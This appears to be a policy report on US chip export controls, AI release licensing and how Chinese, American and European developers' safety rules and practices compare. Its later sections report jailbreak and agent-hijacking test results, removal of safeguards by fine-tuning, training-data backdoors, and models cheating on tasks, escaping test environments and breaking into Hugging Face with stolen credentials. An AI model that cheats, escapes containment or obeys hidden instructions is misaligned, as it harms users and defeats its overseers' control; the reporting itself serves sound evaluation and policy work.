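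A study of 156 suppliers examined how their share prices responded to BIS listings of their customers from 2010 to 2022. It estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market, and used this to predict how they would have moved without the listing. In the 20 days after a listing, the shares fell about 2.5% further than predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them.

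Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the researchers also checked the firms' accounts. They compared each supplier with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to those firms, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within the three years. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese firms. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared the unlisted customers would pass goods on to listed firms, or that BIS would restrict them next.

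The listed Chinese firms adjusted more easily, keeping about the same number of suppliers by replacing American ones with Chinese ones. Some of the business that American firms lost went to companies in other countries that already supplied the Chinese firms. These companies' revenue rose, especially if they were based in countries allied with the United States. For example, Chinese firms bought more from ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on chips, until the Dutch government restricted its exports several years later.

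These results are a rough guide to AI chips, because most of the listed firms were in telecommunications, transport and electronics, and the listings end before the AI boom. The method may also overstate the national loss. If an American rival picked up a customer that an affected supplier dropped, the rival's gain would widen the measured difference even though the country had lost nothing. The revenue estimate leaves out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most, but including them gives similar, less precise results.

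### The forecasts of decline

In 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members make the chips, commissioned a much gloomier forecast from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Varas and Varadarajan (2020), in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, divided the market into 32 product lines. They assumed that Chinese buyers would replace 50% to 100% of their American chips in lines where a foreign supplier already had at least 10% of the world market, 30% to 40% where only smaller suppliers existed, and none where American firms had more than 90% of the market.

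One forecast covered two scenarios: Washington keeping its existing restrictions on Huawei and other companies on the Entity List, or banning all chip sales to Chinese customers.

| | 2018 | Forecast if restrictions stayed | Forecast under a full ban | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 53.4% (2025) |
| US chip revenue | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | about $425 billion (2025) |
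| US research spending | $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion | $62.7 billion (2024) |

The latest figures come from the association itself. Opportimes (2026) reports the association's estimate of the 2025 share, and Converge Digest's *U.S. semi industry sets sights on $701B market with historic reinvestments* gives research spending and a 50.4% share for 2024. The revenue figure is the 2025 share of the $795.6 billion in world sales reported in LaRocca's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). Market share is the fairest comparison because BCG based its dollar forecasts on a market of 2018's size.

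BCG expected the losses within three to five years, so they should have appeared by 2025. Neither of its scenarios occurred exactly, because Washington went well beyond the 2019 restrictions but never banned all chip sales to China. American firms gained share anyway, probably because demand for AI chips grew so quickly elsewhere, and they might have gained more without the controls. Even so, BCG was wrong about the mechanism. It predicted that lost Chinese revenue would force American firms to cut research and then lose customers in other countries, but their research spending rose by more than half.

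CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no effect of the recent chip controls on innovation at American firms. That result is consistent with the steady capital spending reported in the New York Fed study.

Newer forecasts still predict large losses. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if American chip makers lost the Chinese market entirely. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls* reports that ITIF put the initial loss at $77 billion in sales, of which South Korea would gain $21 billion, the European Union $15 billion, Taiwan $14 billion and China $9 billion, or about 12%. In BCG's full-ban scenario, China gained 7 of the 18 points of market share that American firms lost, or 39%. The difference matters for the argument about influence because a sale that moves to a Korean company does little to spread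 Chinese technology.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to comply with American limits and earned $12 billion to $15 billion from it in China in 2024. When Commerce blocked the chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, examines whether making chips for China would take them from American customers. If Nvidia's suppliers are already working at full capacity, a ban on Chinese buyers costs the company less, because it mostly changes who gets the chips.

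### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Critics often cite the quality of Chinese models as proof that the controls failed. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion article, made this argument about Z.ai, which Commerce put on the Entity List in January 2025. About six months later the company released GLM-4.5, which the article describes as matching or exceeding Western standards in coding and reasoning. The article also reports that GLM-4.5 ran on eight Nvidia H20 chips, which weakens the example because the blacklisted developer was still using American hardware.

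The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who believes chip controls are futile because China can use its other advantages to assemble enough computing power. Huang wants to sell more chips to China, so his view deserves some caution.

A narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe the gap that would have existed without them. Suppose Chinese developers were 12 months behind when the controls began and are 6 months behind now. The controls account for 4 of those 6 months if the developers would have been only 2 months behind with unlimited access to chips, and for none of them if they would have been 6 months behind anyway.

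Chinese developers also had ways around the controls. DeepSeek stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its models in China. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers by late 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. Some of the progress that critics cite may therefore be due to leaks in the controls. Defenders have a similar problem, because a lasting American lead could come from bigger budgets or more experienced researchers rather than the controls.

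Some evidence from the Chinese side points to a shortage of computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Business Times, cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations who said capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents abroad. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), which opposes wider controls, also attributes the lag in Chinese models to limits on computing power.

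The Moonshot source is anonymous and may have hoped to influence officials in Washington or Beijing. But a company looking for investors has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, and its actions are consistent with the account. Chinese companies would hardly bother to train models in Malaysia if they could get enough good chips at home. The controls probably slowed them, though this evidence can't show by how many months.

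### The H200 chips that Beijing refused

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip more powerful than the H20 but weaker than Nvidia's best line, Blackwell. BIS (2026) implemented this in a January rule that moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. IFP estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

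*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a February 2026 Brookings commentary, lists the US conditions for chip sales to China. Exports could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, sellers had to check that buyers were not military users, and the US government would collect 25% of the price. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May Nvidia had not sold any of them an H200 because Chinese authorities would not let the companies buy the chips.

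Brookings published two analyses of this policy. The February commentary defended the looser rules, arguing that strict controls made sense only if superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, was close. If progress had reached a plateau, it said, controls would cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones. The plateau claim soon looked wrong, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in cyber ability in April. Its other argument, that Chinese developers were producing capable models despite the controls, does not depend on a plateau.

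The June commentary concluded that American firms had lost the Chinese AI chip market for good. It gave four reasons for Beijing's refusal:

- Beijing puts a strong domestic chip industry ahead of better AI models in the short term.
- It expects Washington to change the rules again. Commerce allowed the H20, blocked it and then allowed it again within a few months.
- Chinese companies can work around the lack of American chips by adapting their models to domestic ones, as DeepSeek did with Huawei's.
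- Beijing cares more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the most capable model.

Only the second reason clearly results from unpredictable American policy. China might have protected its chip makers anyway. Brookings notes that Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market for years while a Chinese payment card network, UnionPay, improved. Mastercard got its licence only in 2020. BCG expected China's industrial policy to raise the country's self-sufficiency in chips from 14% to between 25% and 40% by 2025, even without further American restrictions.

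The controls still helped Beijing's effort to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. Chinese companies had little reason to buy worse chips at home while they could get American ones, but after 2019 they had to consider losing access. Huawei, cut off from American technology, released a phone in 2023 with an advanced 7-nanometer chip made in China. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese firms would supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. For simpler chips, CSIS attributes the shift to government pressure and better Chinese products as well as fear of new controls.

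The TrendForce projection is hard to reconcile with the claim in Brookings' June commentary that American firms have "exactly zero market share" in China. TrendForce may have expected Nvidia's sales to resume. Either way, Chinese firms were gaining market share.

Relaxing the controls has not won the market back so far. Nvidia got permission to sell the H20 again in July 2025, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making the chip. The same thing then happened with the H200. According to Brookings, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had rushed to buy the H20 in early 2025, and Chinese developers would still be delighted to have more American computing power.

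The H200 offer was not quite a fair test of the case for relaxing controls. Washington offered an older chip with a 25% charge, after reversing its policy twice in a year. Chinese developers could also rent better American chips abroad, which may have made the H200 easier to refuse. A more generous offer before 2022 might have kept many more customers, but Beijing's plans for its own chip industry were already under way.

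### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

As chip sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review. Data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies. By selling chips to these data centers, Nvidia kept some of the Chinese business it seemed to have lost.

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November is intended to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measures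 how much computing a set of chips can do.

The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 16,000 units per chip. A data center could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese developer without passing it, but not 800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule counts linked data centers together, so 800 chips split between two sites would still exceed the threshold if the sites work as one system.

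The rule also covers chips that a data center already owns, so an operator may need permission to start renting them to a Chinese company years after buying them. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, with an exclusion for computing used only to run certain commercial systems that recommend products or videos.

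A second part of the rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sellers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore build a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The Business Times reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, so honest customers there may lose supplies too. A June Brookings commentary had warned that extending chip controls to third countries would isolate American companies from the world market.

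The rule added to uncertainty for data centers that had already signed contracts. According to National Law Review, BIS now holds that renting this computing power to Chinese companies has broken its rules since 2023, although many operators thought it was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

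### The reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The Business Times published the most detailed account of the rule's likely effects in late November, citing unnamed people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date, and the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

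Z.ai's delay began before the rule could have had much effect. One source blamed it partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation, which are the developers' own measures, not export controls. Moonshot reportedly had trouble with these safeguards too, and turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. The company has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, distinguishes the effects of limits on rented chips from those of safeguards against distillation. Developers first build a model's general abilities in a large training run, which takes enormous computing power, and then refine it for particular tasks. Chan expects the safeguards to slow refinement, and so the smaller updates, in the near term. He expects the limits on rented chips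 to mostly delay the large runs behind flagship models.

The Moonshot forecast also assumes the company loses all its overseas computing power, which may not happen. BIS could grant some licences, and Moonshot was looking for more capacity in Europe, though the rule applies there too. It also planned to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week and says it performs like models three or four times its size.

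Chinese chips could eventually replace the rented ones. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. In June, Brookings had cited his work as evidence that Chinese companies could meet their needs with domestic chips. Both statements may be true, because running a finished model takes much less sustained computing than training a new one.

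Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions. If so, the rule would gain the United States time but reduce its future leverage.

The rule may also be a better test of chip controls than the narrowing gap is. Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centers than other Chinese developers do, some of which combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai during 2027, the loss of rented chips would be a likely cause. If all four keep their earlier pace, the controls probably mattered less than supporters think. Researchers would need to account for distillation, since the companies may not depend on it equally.

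### How chips differ from models

Replacing Nvidia's products requires factories, specialized machines and software, and some of the machines come from allied countries that have also restricted exports. Chip controls can therefore keep scarce products from buyers for years, whereas customers can copy an open-weight model freely and often replace a hosted one within days.

Those customers can also return to American models once they regain access, whereas Beijing is unlikely to abandon the chip industry it has spent years building. Foreign governments could still make returning difficult by favoring their own developers, as China did with chips.

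Chip controls cost American firms revenue, but they at least slow a competitor such as Moonshot, which can't rent the chips it needs to build its next model. The June order on Anthropic's models applied to every foreigner, including customers in allied countries who were not building rival AI. Losing those customers' business did nothing to hold back Chinese developers, though the order may have done so by interrupting distillation.

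Chip controls can reduce the competitive harm of holding back an American model, because a hold of fixed length uses up a smaller share of a longer lead. Delays at Moonshot alone might not lengthen the lead, though, since DeepSeek or another Chinese developer that trains domestically could release a strong model in the meantime.

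## Whether foreign developers work under weaker rules

If customers move to a foreign developer, the effect on safety depends on the rules that developer works under and what it does voluntarily. Rules can cover safety (testing for dangerous abilities such as hacking), security (protecting model weights and users' data), and transparency (publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents). China has the strictest rule about which services may launch, but its developers publish much less about safety than the leading American ones do.

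### The rules in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Before release | Continuing duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing with the internet regulator | Labels on AI-generated content; the provider answers for its model's output | In force |
| European Union | Risk assessment and adversarial testing of the largest models | Reports of serious incidents | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
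| California (SB 53) | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar to California | Incident reports; yearly independent audits from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |
| US federal government | Review of up to 30 days | No general duty | Voluntary |

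The table follows Graylin and Rosenwasser's comparison, published in July. Details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Only China requires developers to pass a government review before release. More than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, and products must display their filing numbers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. But its review focuses on whether a service gives the public answers that Chinese law forbids, including political ones, so a model that is good at breaking into a bank's network could still pass.

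The Chinese rules also cover services offered to the public in China. They have little effect on a company in Brazil that downloads the weights and runs the model itself, although the developer may have trained the same model to satisfy the Chinese regulator.

Chinese officials worry about dangerous abilities but have mostly dealt with them through guidance. In September, TC260, a national standards committee under the internet regulator, issued the third version of its guidelines in three years. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses models that hide their abilities from evaluators, resist being shut down, or attack real systems from inside a test. It also lists other countries' export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain.

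Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, agreed in an interview (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that the framework is not compulsory, but said that regulators can use it to assess companies. Developers therefore have some reason to follow it.

China may soon adopt binding rules on dangerous AI behavior. In May, three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper actions. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report reprinted by The Standard, China has also begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first in the world.

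The EU's AI Act focuses more directly on dangerous abilities. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The developer can contest the presumption. If it stands, the developer must assess the model's risks, have testers try to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. Unlike the Chinese system, the Act doesn't require government approval before release.

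The American state laws mainly require large developers to write their own safety plans and report serious incidents to the government. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it covers. Bad publicity would probably deter such companies more than the fine.

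The federal review is voluntary, and the White House has not published its criteria. Unless it sends a letter like the one in June, the US government therefore requires less of a developer before release than the Chinese government does. The claim that Chinese developers work under weaker rules is wrong if the comparison is with US federal law. It is more plausible for rules on hacking and weapons, where California and the EU have binding requirements and China relies mostly on guidance.

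### What developers disclose

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a review by SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a company's published safety result to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had a result out by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

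The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the Chinese filing process requires some testing. The count also gives a minor variant of an old model the same weight as a flagship. A count of American releases by the same method would probably also find many without a safety report, though the leading American labs usually publish one for their main models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the two countries' developers. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

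| Developer | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
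| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The three highest-scoring companies are all American or American-owned, and each scores more than a full grade point above any Chinese company. But a customer who switched from xAI to Z.ai, which is Chinese, would be moving to a company with a slightly higher score.

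The Future of Life Institute rates Z.ai and Alibaba above both Meta and xAI on current harms, and Chinese law may be part of the reason. The institute writes that the ratings of all three Chinese companies it rated largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. Its panel described their policy of leaving the most serious risks to the government as "complete passivity". All three fail on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities.

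The index partly measures companies' willingness to disclose their safety practices. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. A company that tests carefully but doesn't disclose its tests would get a low grade. That grade would still matter to customers, who can't rely on tests they know nothing about.

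The leading American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached certain danger levels, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. California can require a company to publish its safety framework, but the company may be able to rewrite commitments it finds inconvenient.

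### How well the safeguards hold

The best-known evidence against Chinese models is CAISI's 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

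CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran local copies of the weights instead of using DeepSeek's service. The results therefore don't reflect any extra filters on DeepSeek's website, but they fairly represent what a company gets when it downloads the model.

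One of the American models was gpt-oss, which OpenAI lets anyone download. According to the Manhattan Institute, it resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights was not what made DeepSeek easy to hijack. DeepSeek may have put less effort into safeguards, which is a simpler explanation than the institute's suggestion that China may have chosen weak ones deliberately. The institute offers no evidence for that suggestion.

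Newer tests found that DeepSeek V4 Pro has safeguards, but that they are easy to bypass. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that the model blocked every harmful request made directly, but that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the subject. One public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked without any changes. AISI's testers got past the safeguards with even less effort, usually by just asking again a few times when the model refused a hacking task.

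CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be harder to jailbreak or hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. But it also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and would help with cyberattacks.

In July tests, Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The tests can't show how much better American safeguards were, because UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the outer ones. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warned in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for users when instructions are ambiguous.

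American safeguards can fail too. According to the UK government, AISI found a way around the protections of every system it tested, and the strength of those protections varied between companies. The practical difference is how much skill and time an attacker needs. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, but a jailbreak that was already public bypassed DeepSeek's.

The differences among American developers are also very wide. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published test results for leading models, which measure, among other things, how often an AI agent cheats on its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates across 25 scenarios:

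- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%
- Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1%
- xAI's Grok 4.7: 50.9%
- Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8%

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* adds that models from Z.ai and Moonshot also had rates of at least 10%, but the two worst results it names are from American companies.

Gray Swan also tested how often hidden instructions could take over a model within 15 attempts. Two Google models had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia. Gray Swan sells AI security, so it gains from showing that models are vulnerable. It also developed some of its tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last, which suggests the partnership didn't skew the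 ranking in Nvidia's favor.

Safeguards on a developer's internal testing can also fail. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was sealed off. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

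Chinese models have also escaped test environments. Researchers said in August that Kimi K3 had bypassed the one AISI was using, according to The Standard. AISI has found that every model it tested sometimes tries to cheat on its hacking tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of attempted cheating of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus on the terms for releasing models to the public and neglect how developers contain them, which is where OpenAI failed. A licence for foreign users would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not given anyone outside the company access to the test. OpenAI did report the break-in, but Chinese developers publish so little that outsiders can't tell whether similar accidents have happened at their labs.

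### User data and insecure code

Customers who use a Chinese developer's own service also send it their data. The Manhattan Institute points out that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work. The risk of the state obtaining this data largely disappears if the customer downloads the model, since a private copy sends nothing back to the developer, according to AISI.

A downloaded model could still contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant one. It says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. But users have no reliable way to check, so the absence of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

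There is better evidence that some Chinese models write worse code for certain users. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even though the topic was irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%.

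This could be sabotage or a side effect of training models to treat certain subjects as hostile. Either way, the code is equally unsafe for a government agency. The Manhattan Institute has a reason to emphasize these findings because it argues for American open-weight models, but CrowdStrike and Booz Allen produced them independently.

### Why open weights matter more than nationality

Most of the protections regulators want depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. AISI points out that once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses all these options for downloaded copies. This applies equally to developers in Paris, Hangzhou and California.

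The safeguards inside the model don't last either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) cites AISI's finding that a few dozen examples can remove these safeguards in minutes. TC260's framework also acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't send a fix to every copy. Even much stricter Chinese rules would therefore not affect the copies of GLM-5.2 already on foreign servers.

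Existing law does little to constrain the people who make such changes. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers whose models pass the training threshold, and it treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change is significant. Gomes observes that removing a safeguard takes far too little computing power to count as a significant change. Rules on the finished product may still apply, and criminal law applies if the user commits a crime, but both usually take effect after the harm.

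Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, doubts that restricting open weights is the right approach. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the service that lets customers adapt the model. He also argues that restrictions move users to places with less supervision, and he prefers controls built into the chips that run the models.

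The experiment shows that closed models have a similar weakness when customers can retrain them. But OpenAI can check what customers upload or close the service, and nobody can do either once the weights are downloaded. His evidence that users move comes mainly from chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that staff used banned AI tools. Neither is evidence of what happens when a government restricts a model.

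Open weights also let companies keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change or disappear. Axios reported that Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 for an investigation that American models had refused to help with.

A developer's nationality still matters indirectly, because Chinese companies publish many of the strong open models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion parameters had licences that allow almost any use, against 29% of American releases of that size. A customer who leaves a closed American model for a cheap alternative is therefore likely to end up using a Chinese open model.

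Supervision of an open-weight model depends on who runs it. Moonshot can monitor and ban customers of its own service. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller American firms can host open-weight models for their customers, and they are subject to American law no matter who trained the model. A customer who switches from Claude to a Chinese model on an American cloud is therefore still using a provider under American jurisdiction. Nobody supervises a company that runs the weights on its own servers, although most such companies do not want to remove safeguards.

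For these honest customers, the more likely loss is protection against outsiders. If a firm replaced one of Google's best models with Kimi K3.1 Pro in its email system, the chance that an attacker takes over the model within 15 attempts would rise from 2.3% to 64.7%, by Gray Swan's figures. The firm could add its own filters, but a small firm may not know it needs them.

Licensing changes little for people who want to misuse a model, because they can get open weights anyway. It could matter more if it pushes more money and talent toward the next open release.

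A developer's last real chance to limit harm comes before publication. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of the public K3.1 Pro, though that lowered the model's hacking score only modestly. No law that applies to these companies abroad required either step.

### Moving to a European developer

Some customers who leave American developers would choose a European one, which might be under stricter rules. Mistral, the leading European developer, must comply with the EU's AI Act, which has no US federal equivalent. EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability law that makes AI developers liable for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence.

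Stricter law has not yet led to better practice, since Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. The company told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, which relies heavily on open models. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the EU could start enforcing its AI Act against developers of the largest models, so the next edition will be a fairer test of the law.

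The legal difference is also smaller than it looks, because the AI Act imposes the same duties on any developer that offers a model in the EU, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. American customers who use the same models benefit from some of that work. However, European regulators can more easily inspect and fine a company in Paris than one in Beijing, especially if the Beijing company's only presence in Europe is downloaded copies of its model.

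## Whether licensing weakens US leadership in AI governance

Leadership in AI governance is a country's influence over the rules, standards and safeguards that other countries and developers adopt. A country can have a lot of influence without selling much AI. European developers are well behind American ones, yet OpenAI and Anthropic must follow the EU's AI Act when they offer models in Europe. Losing customers therefore doesn't necessarily reduce US influence, and critics of licensing need to explain why it would.

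### Four channels of influence

A government can affect how other countries govern AI in four main ways:

- Other governments copy its laws.
- Its companies' products carry safeguards to users abroad.
- Its diplomats and experts have seats and votes in the bodies that write treaties and technical standards.
- Its scientists test models well enough for other governments to rely on their methods and results.

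A release delay has almost no effect on the first channel. Legislators in Ottawa or Seoul can copy an American law whether or not Fable 5 is on sale, but there is little federal law for them to copy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with export controls and supply-chain designations. Compliance Week contrasts the release controls Beijing published in 2023 with the three that Washington put together within a month. Export licensing also doesn't stop foreign legislators from copying California's safety law.

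Delays do affect the second channel, because anyone who uses a hosted American model also gets its developer's filters and monitoring. Foreigners who couldn't use Fable 5 lost that protection only if they moved to a less protected model, and most could fall back on an older American one. There is little sign that many switched permanently, so the loss was probably small.

A delay takes away no seat or vote, though it may annoy governments whose support American diplomats need.

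It could even strengthen the fourth channel, because government testers get more time with a model before the public does. CAISI and its British counterpart AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 about three weeks after the controls on Anthropic ended, so the dispute had not stopped them working together. Secrecy is a bigger threat to this channel, since other governments can't use results they never see. De Mooy reported that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing assessments. If that is accurate, the instruction would matter more here than any delay, although the Kimi K3 assessment still came out.

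Testing also depends on skilled people. Mint observes that global talent helped build American leadership in AI, and that the June letter shut out foreign researchers at American labs. But the 18-day restriction in 2026 can't explain the earlier fall in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that this number had fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in 2025 alone.

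### How allies reacted in June

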